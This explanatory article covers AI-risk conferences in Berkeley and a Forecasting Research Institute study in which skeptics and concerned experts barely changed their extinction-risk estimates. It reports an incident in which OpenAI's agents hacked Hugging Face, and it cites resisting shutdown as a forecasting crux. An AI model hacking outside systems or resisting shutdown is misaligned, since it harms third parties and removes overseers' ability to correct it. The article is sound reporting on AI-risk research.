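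Hashim wrote that leaving the 2025 conference "felt like coming back from the Moon". Attendees had discussed whether democracy could survive an AI boom, while everyone else was asking whether an AI crash would bring down the market. Hashim mostly wanted the outside world to catch up, but also warned people focused on catastrophic risks to take a crash extremely seriously, because it would make those risks harder to prepare for. The institute linked to the article and thanked "constructive critics like Boaz", presumably the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, but no fuller reply has surfaced.

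By October 2026, attendees disagreed less than before, and they were frightened. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents run most AI research experiments by mid-2027 and set the research agenda by the end of that year. Toner, who had stressed in 2025 how uneven AI's abilities might remain, now argued that even an uneven superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and thought one might be 5 to 10 years away.

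Events probably contributed more to this than conversation did. Pariser and Newton both point to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newton also mentions recent posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about their progress toward recursive self-improvement. He notes that no single lab or country could enforce a limit on intelligence alone, and that the US government opposes such restrictions. Agreement in Berkeley does little to solve that problem, although the Golden Gate Institute for AI listed a White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, among the speakers.

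### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding test of whether discussion changes minds. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 concerned about it. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would never recover. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields.

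The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, far more than a weekend conference allows for one question.

Results published in 2024 show that the two groups barely moved. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Only part of the concerned group's drop came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

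Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants also did not expect near-term evidence to settle the matter. The researchers asked them to find cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist attempts to shut them down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

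The remaining disagreement came largely from different starting assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

This study was small and covered catastrophe rather than timelines. The researchers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so a more typical group might have changed their views more. Still, the study gives a reason not to expect a good conversation to end a dispute, even when everyone comes to understand it.

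The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The skeptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Some skeptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so they called for the same policy response.
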